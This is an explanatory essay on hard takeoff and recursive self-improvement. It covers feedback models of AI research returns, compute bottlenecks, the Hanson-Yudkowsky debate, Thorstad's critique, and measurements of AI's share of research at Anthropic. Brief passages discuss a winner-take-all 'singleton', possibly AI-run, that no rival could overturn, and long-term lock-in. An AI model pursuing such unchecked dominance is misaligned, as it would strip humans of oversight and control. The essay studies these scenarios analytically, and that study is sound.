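# Hard Takeoff, the Limits of Technology, and Whether a World of Superintelligence Would Last

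## The picture and the three claims it rests on

Hard takeoff is a hypothetical transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to superintelligence, so fast that governments, companies and other institutions have no time to respond. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including scientific work and social skill. Hard takeoff is usually part of a larger picture of the future, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI, and each improvement makes them better at that research, until they produce superintelligence. In this picture, superintelligence then invents nearly everything that the laws of physics allow, within years or less. Whatever arrangement of power comes out of that period lasts for ages.

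The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written some of the most compact versions of this picture. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he says that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence may take "days rather than years". He expects the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing, self-reproducing interstellar probes, an end to ageing, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He thinks this system might well have no rival. He also argues that it would keep its top goal, since an agent that wants X has a reason not to turn itself into one that wants Y.

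Even Bostrom does not treat all this as a single package. In a later short essay, Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, speaks of "weeks, hours", but he leaves room for a transition that is gradual and "multi-polar", with several powers instead of one. So it helps to take the picture apart into the claims that it joins:

- The speed claim: the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is fast.
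- The technology claim: soon afterwards, technology approaches its limits.
- The persistence claim: the world that results lasts.

### Where the picture comes from

The oldest part of the picture is a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased in a 1958 tribute. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people had known them. The remark does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, repeats it and notes that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind.

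In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now means AI progress that accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good only implies the repetition, in which each better machine designs a still better one.

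Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many retellings omit this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. The argument also doesn't specify how long a round of redesign takes, which could be an afternoon or a decade.

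The dates in this picture come from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1993 he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that developments people had put "a million years" away, if they expected them at all, would then probably happen within the next century. Vinge also described the singularity as the point at which existing models of the world stop working, and said he could offer only analogies for what comes after it. If nobody can model the world after the transition, there is little ground for the persistence claim, which says that this world will last.

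Bostrom's later account is the purest form of the technology claim. In an interview with Shah, he describes a "telescoping of the future", in which invention speeds up so much that developments that once seemed millennia away arrive soon after the transition to machine intelligence. He has in mind the "whole panoply" of physically possible technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts more modestly that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Decades of progress might still leave technology very far from what physics allows, so evidence for this forecast does not support Bostrom's.

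The word "singularity" has made these positions easier to confuse. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings in use, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the point on an S-shaped curve where growth begins to slow. He complains that writers conflate things that would probably, but not necessarily, happen together. In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do that; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality some time before then.

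### How fast counts as hard

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, sorts takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (The "weeks" of his 2009 essay fall between fast and moderate.) The classification also depends on which milestone counts as the end, since a takeoff could be fast to one milestone and moderate to the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists the milestones in Bostrom's model. The first after human level is "crossover", the point from which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. The next is when a single system matches the whole of human civilisation, followed by "strong superintelligence".

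In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth rather than these milestones. He calls a takeoff slow if world output finishes doubling over some four-year period before its first one-year doubling begins. By the same rule, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked historical estimates of world output for doublings that would have failed this kind of test. For each doubling, he looked for an earlier one that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no sign of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less, though the records for that period are sparse. A takeoff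 that failed Christiano's test would therefore be the first such exception in about 5,000 years.

Bostrom and Christiano are timing different stretches of history, so their verdicts can differ even on a single imagined growth path. The set-up comes from a comment on an online post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. World output is the sum of separate contributions from human work and AI work. Suppose the human part starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the AI part starts at 1.4 and triples every year.

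| Year | Human part | AI part | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 4.2 | 107.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.6 | 118.7 | 11% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.8 | 147.1 | 24% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 113.4 | 226.0 | 54% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 340.2 | 456.1 | 102% |

Suppose world output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, and first doubles within a single year between year 4 and year 5. By Christiano's test this is a slow, or soft, takeoff. Suppose also that the AI systems of the first four years are powerful but uneven in their abilities, that the first system to match people in all areas appears in year 4, and that superintelligence follows three days later. The takeoff is then fast by Bostrom's categories and hard by anyone's threshold. It is still slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling was complete before the one-year doubling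 began.

His verdict depends on how fast AI output grows. With the same human growth, the path no longer counts as slow once AI output multiplies by more than about 3.2 a year. At tenfold growth, world output rises by only about 26 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the process is just as smooth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the general point that AI may improve gradually and still have no large effect on the economy until it is almost transformative, so a takeoff that is slow in technology can be fast in GDP.

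*What A Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, by Tom Davidson, measures takeoff differently, as the time it takes AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 per cent. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate of about three years for this, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

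Speed and smoothness are separate matters, so people who disagree about smoothness may still agree that the change will be enormous. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both expect change to become very fast eventually. In their long debate, Yudkowsky argues for a sudden jump within one local project, and Hanson for a more gradual process spread across many. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely".

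Without a number, "hard takeoff" can mean anything from minutes to about a year. "Soft takeoff" is the same transition spread over years or decades, with visible intermediate stages. Even a soft takeoff can be too fast to be reassuring. On the path in the table, AI's share of world output rises from a quarter in year 3 to three quarters in year 5.

### What it means for technology to approach its limits

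The technology claim is false on a plain reading, so it needs careful wording. The design space is the set of all arrangements of matter and instructions that physics allows, whether or not anyone could ever find them. Even a device with 1,000 parts, each of which can take two forms, has 2 to the power of 1,000 possible designs, or about 10^301, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe near 10^80. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, draws the natural conclusion: "Almost all possible technologies will never be invented", however long and hard anyone explores.

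Bostrom can accept this, because the interesting version of his claim is about capabilities. A capability is something a technology lets its owner do, such as storing a bit or curing a disease, and many designs can provide the same one. Someone who can already store bits as densely as physics permits loses little by never seeing the other ways to do it. Technological maturity is the state in which people or machines have essentially all the important capabilities that anyone can attain. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that all the capabilities physics allows will eventually arrive if scientific and technological effort continues. The conjecture sets no date, but the technology claim adds that they will arrive soon after superintelligence.

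### How the claims depend on each other

Technology could reach maturity after a slow transition. Sandberg gives a simple model in which there is only so much to know. If X is the stock of knowledge and K is everything knowable, then

X′ = a(K − X)X,

where X′ is the rate at which knowledge grows and a is a constant that sets the pace. Growth is nearly exponential at first, at a rate close to aK, and flattens out as X nears K. Solving the equation gives a time of about 4.4/(aK) to get from 10 to 90 per cent of what is knowable. If early growth runs at 5 per cent a year, that takes 88 years. At 500 per cent a year it takes less than eleven months. Both paths end at the same ceiling, so the speed claim affects the date of maturity and leaves the question of whether it ever comes untouched.

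A world could also become stable with most of technology still undiscovered. Vinge describes a future in which computer hardware stops improving, no machine ever "wakes up", and people get what looks like a golden age but is also the end of progress. A government strong enough to forbid research could deliberately cause a similar halt.

A fast transition could also end in a world that does not last, because faster invention brings forward dangerous technologies as well as useful ones. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity. He observes that defence against new threats often depends on institutions, which move more slowly than technological discovery. If such recipes exist, a faster transition makes the persistence claim less likely to be true.

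Ord argues that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The winner might set up what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single state, coalition or AI-run institution that no rival could overturn. Technological maturity would also help a singleton survive, since no new invention could upset it.

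Because of these links, each claim's probability should be estimated assuming the earlier claims are true, rather than separately. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these estimates. Someone who gives the speed claim 70 per cent, the technology claim 70 per cent if the transition is fast, and the persistence claim 70 per cent if both of those hold should give all three together about 34 per cent.

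### Which evidence bears on which claim

The evidence on the speed claim comes from AI research itself. The claim depends heavily on the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Records of past progress in algorithms provide evidence about r. Trials in which AI systems attempt real research show how much of the research effort they could supply. The time it takes to train and test a new system limits how quickly one round of improvement can follow another.

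Physics bears on the technology claim mostly by setting an upper limit on what technology can do. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold, which is roughly 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. We can't infer from this bound when or how anyone could build a memory close to it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends an intermediate kind of work, showing that a plausible engineering route to some technology exists, given enough resources. That is easier than predicting when the technology will arrive. The word "soon" in the technology claim needs separate evidence about how long experiments, factories and supply chains take when thinking is no longer the slow part.

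The persistence claim depends on politics and institutional design as much as on technology. A central quantity is the hazard rate, the probability per year that a surviving order falls to a rival or a revolt. It depends partly on defence-dominance, meaning that resources are much easier to hold than to seize. An order can also change from within through value drift, a gradual and unintended change in the goals that an agent or institution acts on. Lock-in, an event that largely settles some previously open feature of the long-run future, requires both the hazard rate and value drift to stay low for a very long time. The evidence comes from the history of states and institutions, models of conflict, and tests of whether AI systems keep their goals through copying and retraining.

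## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or slow down

In his 2014 book, Bostrom reduces the speed of a takeoff to one equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. After crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence.

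In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which intelligence grows is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system. The equation can't be used to predict growth until somebody measures both terms. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of improvement is I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. All three paths satisfy the equation, and a feeling that AI is easy or hard to improve isn't enough to choose between them.

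### The feedback model

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so economists who study the question mostly use software efficiency instead, which is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. In the simplest model, AI does all the AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a month.

When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements are now gone, so the next doubling takes more effort. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, where r is the returns to research. At r = 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times the effort, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times the effort and 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

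The same result follows from a short derivation. Let E be cumulative research effort and S software efficiency. By the definition of r, S = E^r in suitable units. Effort accumulates at a rate proportional to the number of AI researchers, and so to S:

E′ = cS = cE^r, and therefore E′/E = cE^(r − 1),

where c is a constant. The growth rate on the left rises as effort accumulates only if r is greater than 1. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down, although it never stops.

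The table gives the consequences for ten doublings, which make software 1,024 times as efficient, if the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 3,900 years | 6,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 58 months | 214 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 25 months |
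| 2.0 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 days | 10 months |

An r above 1 therefore does not by itself imply a takeoff in Bostrom's "days". The first few doublings take most of the time, because the acceleration has not yet had much effect. To fit all ten into one month at r = 1.2, the first would have to take less than five days. So anyone who predicts a takeoff of days or weeks needs to make a claim about the starting pace as well as r. The later doublings may also be slower than the table suggests, because the model ignores the time needed to train a new system. If a training run takes months, a five-day doubling has to come from something else, unless training first becomes much shorter.

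With r above 1 and no limits, the model also gives a mathematical singularity, with infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 37 months at r = 1.2. Software efficiency has some ceiling, though, and as the software nears it, further effort achieves less, r falls below 1, and growth slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 per cent efficient, nobody can improve it by more than a factor of two. If only five doublings remained before the ceiling, the explosion at r = 1.2 would end after about 16 months, with software 32 times as efficient as at the start.

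The assumption about parallel work is also optimistic, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. Economists write this penalty as an exponent λ, where doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. For a given measured r, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down stays at 1, but the change in either direction is more gradual. With λ = 0.5, ten doublings take 31 months instead of 25 at r = 1.2, and 85 months instead of 214 at r = 0.7. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes its title from this kind of limit.

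### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r over a past period by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research inputs behind it. If efficiency grew faster than the inputs, r is above 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, which they measured by the number of human researchers. Their evidence on efficiency came from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster. They thought the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, on the same chips.

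Other researchers have since made estimates for particular areas. Davidson and Houlden based theirs on computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill gave separate estimates for vision and for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had earlier studied computer chess. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares these estimates with his own, which mostly concerns the cost of running a model rather than training it.

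| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of computing | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

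Four of the five central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. Under Davidson and Houlden's range for r, ten doublings in the feedback model could take anywhere from ten months to 6,000 years.

The data behind these ratios are weak. Tadepalli uses four measures of efficiency growth. The highest comes from the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, he finds that the computing power needed for that score falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The lowest measure, about 9 per cent a year, counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale. For research inputs, he uses growth in staff at AI laboratories, which is about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting r ranges from 0.1 to 1.4, depending on which efficiency measure is the numerator.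 The data also cover different periods, as the staff figures mostly start in late 2022 and the price figures run from April 2024 to November 2025.

Headcount is a poor measure of research effort. A laboratory may have hired sales staff, or people less able than its first employees. It may also have bought far more chips for its researchers, and anyone who leaves the chips out of an estimate will credit the people with progress that the chips made possible.

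### How big and how long

Predicting how much progress a software explosion would bring requires more than an estimate of r. Davidson and Houlden's simulation also uses the initial jump in the pace of software progress when AI takes over the research, which they put at 2 to 32 times, and the distance to the ceiling on efficiency, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They conclude that a software explosion would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they give about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

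The ceiling is the least certain of the three numbers. A ceiling of six orders of magnitude allows about 20 doublings, and a ceiling of sixteen allows about 53. With r at 1.2 throughout and a four-month first doubling, the first 20 doublings take 33 months and the other 33 take less than four months more. Raising the ceiling from six to sixteen orders of magnitude therefore adds little to how long the explosion lasts, but makes the result ten billion times larger. To set the range for Davidson and Houlden, one author interviewed people and asked them to guess how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. He later agreed, in a comment on the paper, that the uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions".

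### While people still do part of the research

The feedback model describes what happens once AI does all the research. Before then, the tasks that only people can do may limit the pace of research, however many AI researchers a laboratory can run.

Tadepalli objects that the usual model treats quantity and quality as interchangeable, so that enough first-year computer science students could match one of the best researchers in the field. He instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. In his model, both have to improve fast enough for growth to accelerate on its own. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce does not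 grow.

He measures capability with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do, based on his estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks. His central estimate for the capability return is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22), far above the threshold of 1. The efficiency return is 1.07, just above the threshold.

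When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. His finding that efficiency growth matters most is more robust. Knowing its true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion happened in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those from the fastest fifth. In his model, AI never takes over all research tasks, and better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue counts only as a gain in efficiency. The model therefore leaves out the routes to an explosion that some forecasters consider most likely.

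Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from many benchmarks, on which doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For growth to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must then at least double the amount of research done, or add about 15 per cent for each point.

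Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent per point. They get it by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, over the 16 points that separate an early-2025 model from a mid-2026 one, though they think fourfold is very likely too high. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research output by a little under half instead of doubling it, so on this estimate AI was speeding up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. But the figure is an average over a period in which AI went from being of little use in research to being quite useful, and they expect it to keep rising. A figure below the threshold now is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when AI can do nearly all of the work.

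Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Reducing that step's computing needs to zero would double the efficiency of the whole process, but progress would then stop until somebody improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", mostly where a computer can easily check whether a change has worked. They add that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at other economically valuable work.

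### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Whether this stops an intelligence explosion depends on how readily computing power and research labour can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution and usually write as σ. In principle, they can estimate it from how far firms shift from labour to computing power when labour becomes relatively more expensive.

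An example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in a laboratory, and its labour grows 1,000-fold while its chips stay the same.

- With σ = 2.58, research output rises about 330-fold.
- With σ = 1, it rises about 32-fold.
- With σ = 0.5, it never quite doubles, even with unlimited labour.
- With σ = 0, it does not rise at all.

There is therefore a limit to what extra thinking can achieve when σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the feedback model. If σ is above 1, the ordinary test applies and r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the inputs counts towards the feedback, so r times that share must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate without end only if existing discoveries make new ones easier so quickly that a constant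 number of human researchers would have produced an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, as does almost everyone else.

They then tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model uses computing power as the input and gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that thinking can largely replace computing power. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically no different from zero, which would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

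The disagreement comes from using different prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories shifted their spending towards it, which is consistent with computing power replacing labour. But the largest models grew so fast that a single full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The laboratories still spent a rising share on experiments, which is consistent with experiments being essential to their research.

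Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much for research as for training its models. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, although the model is supposed to measure the effect of changing it. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 in experiments and only 10 per cent in final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would not change, but nobody has shown that the ratio stayed constant. The first result is also fragile. The paper calls the results of its checks qualitatively similar, but a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowers that result from 2.58 to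 0.89, just below the threshold.

Later work has not settled the matter. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, describe Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill take the middle case, σ = 1, with computing power as about two thirds of the input. Only the remaining third then feeds back, which cuts the effective returns to roughly a third and puts them below 1. Even the highest central value in the table, 1.89, would fall to about 0.6. To get better evidence, they propose experiments in which laboratories randomly assign computing budgets to research teams.

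Forethought replies to the bottleneck argument by noting that better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. Researchers might also learn what they need from small experiments and extrapolate. The first point holds only if the experiments stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective size of the largest models by the same proportion, so the number of experiments at that scale does not change. Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models.

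Gundlach and colleagues retrained older systems with and without particular innovations, and traced most of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help much more at larger scales. If future discoveries are like this, an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips could produce excellent algorithms that nobody has enough computing power to use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more chips, and would look for different ones if the stock were fixed. Researchers cannot tell from past data which explanation is right, because laboratories were adding chips throughout.

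### One project or the whole economy

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, which is unrealistic over several years because more capable AI earns money, which buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological one. In its simulation, full automation of software research together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The two loops together can overcome diminishing returns even if neither could alone. Six years is too slow for any of the usual definitions of a hard takeoff, although growth of this kind is always fastest at the end.

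Hanson and Yudkowsky debated local and economy-wide takeoff in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years but have never been able to redesign the brain that does the improving, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code would be doing just that. He thought this kind of self-improvement should either fizzle out or lead to runaway growth, and that steady growth at a manageable pace would take a coincidence. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produced 1.0006 times as many in the next, and the reaction kept growing because that number was above 1.

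Yudkowsky also drew on human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet humans went to the Moon. He thought this suggested that a few insights into the architecture of minds could make an enormous difference, and that one team might find them first.

Hanson drew on economic history instead. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But the first farmers did not take over the world, and Britain industrialised first without leaving other countries permanently behind. Innovations spread through trade, copying and people who change jobs. He thought most progress, in AI as elsewhere, consists of many small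 improvements and a large stock of accumulated knowledge, which no single project could produce alone.

The feedback model shows where r enters this dispute. Take two laboratories on the same path, one four months behind the other, with no exchange of ideas between them. When the second one starts, the leader's software is twice as efficient. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, its advantage depends on r:

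- At r = 0.7, the lead has shrunk to about 4 per cent.
- At r = 1.2, it has grown to about sixfold.
- At r = 2, it has grown to about a hundredfold.

If r is below 1, Hanson is right even without an argument about how ideas spread. If r is well above 1, ideas have to spread within weeks for the follower to stay competitive. The laboratories' choices then matter a great deal, because a company that keeps its best models and methods to itself prevents much of the leakage that Hanson's argument relies on.

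AI's development since 2008 partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Progress has needed huge amounts of data and computing power as well as many separate improvements, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a small team with a few deep insights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. But AI now does a substantial part of the programming in the laboratories that build it, so the loop Yudkowsky described exists at least in part, though it operates within companies that have thousands of employees and very large supplies of chips.

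### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. They claim that self-improving AI would improve at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad replies in particular to Bostrom and to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence should bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

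Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence, and he finds mostly analogies and suggestive examples. He adds that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many parts moves at the speed of its slowest part, and that chips and energy are limited. Finally, he argues that adding resources may increase intelligence only slightly. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. So even if AI could repeatedly double its computing power, each doubling might raise its intelligence by the same modest amount.

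Ideas do become harder to find, and the feedback model already includes this. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 78 per cent more effort than the last, but growth still accelerates because the workforce has doubled. Thorstad would need to show that ideas in AI software become harder to find quickly enough to put r below 1. Evidence from other industries, where success doesn't multiply the number of researchers, can't show that by itself.

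The Epoch Capabilities Index fits Thorstad's description of linear gains, since each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points. But equal steps on a test can bring equal percentage gains in research output, and percentage gains compound. The 15 per cent threshold is the test of whether they compound fast enough. The present rough estimate is 9 per cent, so Thorstad may well be right about today's systems, though not because the scale is linear.

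His strongest argument is about bottlenecks. If experiments and thinking are strong complements, adding AI researchers without adding chips won't produce a lasting explosion, and the existing data can't rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues also side with him against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because in their models growth can slow even when research is fully automated.

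The burden of proof depends on the claim. Growth that continues until AI is orders of magnitude beyond people needs r to stay above 1 over a very long range, and nobody has evidence for that. Making three years of progress in one year requires much less. It could happen even with r somewhat below 1 if the pace jumps enough when AI takes over the research, because growth that starts fast can still produce a lot of progress as it slows down.

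## What measurements of AI research show so far

AI research would be accelerating itself if AI systems were enough to speed up progress in AI while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration". Nobody can observe this condition directly, because the leading laboratories keep adding people and chips. The evidence therefore has to show that AI capability is growing faster than before and that neither hiring nor new chips can explain the change.

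Full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration, and a laboratory could speed up a great deal while people still did part of the work. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Published figures about AI in research usually describe one of four things:

- the share of the work that AI does
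- how much faster AI makes a single task
- how much faster it makes a whole project
- how fast AI capability grows, and whether that rate is rising

AI can write most of a laboratory's code without making AI capabilities improve any faster. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, two for writing code and eight for choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. The laboratory then adopts an AI system that writes 80 per cent of the code, ten times as fast as a person. Coding now takes 0.56 weeks, so the laboratory finishes about 17 per cent more projects a year. But if the easy improvements are running out, and each point on a capability index takes 17 per cent more projects than it did the year before, the index rises no faster than it did then.

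| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 0% | 80% |
| Speed of writing that code | 1× | 10× |
| Length of a project | 10 weeks | 8.6 weeks |
| Capability gained in a year | 14 points | 14 points |

If ideas keep getting harder to find at this rate, the laboratory needs a further gain of 17 per cent next year just to maintain its pace. Faster coding can't provide that, because even if AI wrote all the code instantly, a project would still take eight weeks, a gain of only 7 per cent.

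### The share of the work

Many of the public figures come from Anthropic. According to *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The count covers lines that went into production and that the company's records trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

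The definition matters because people have disputed such numbers before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was probably not true even at Anthropic.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August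 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

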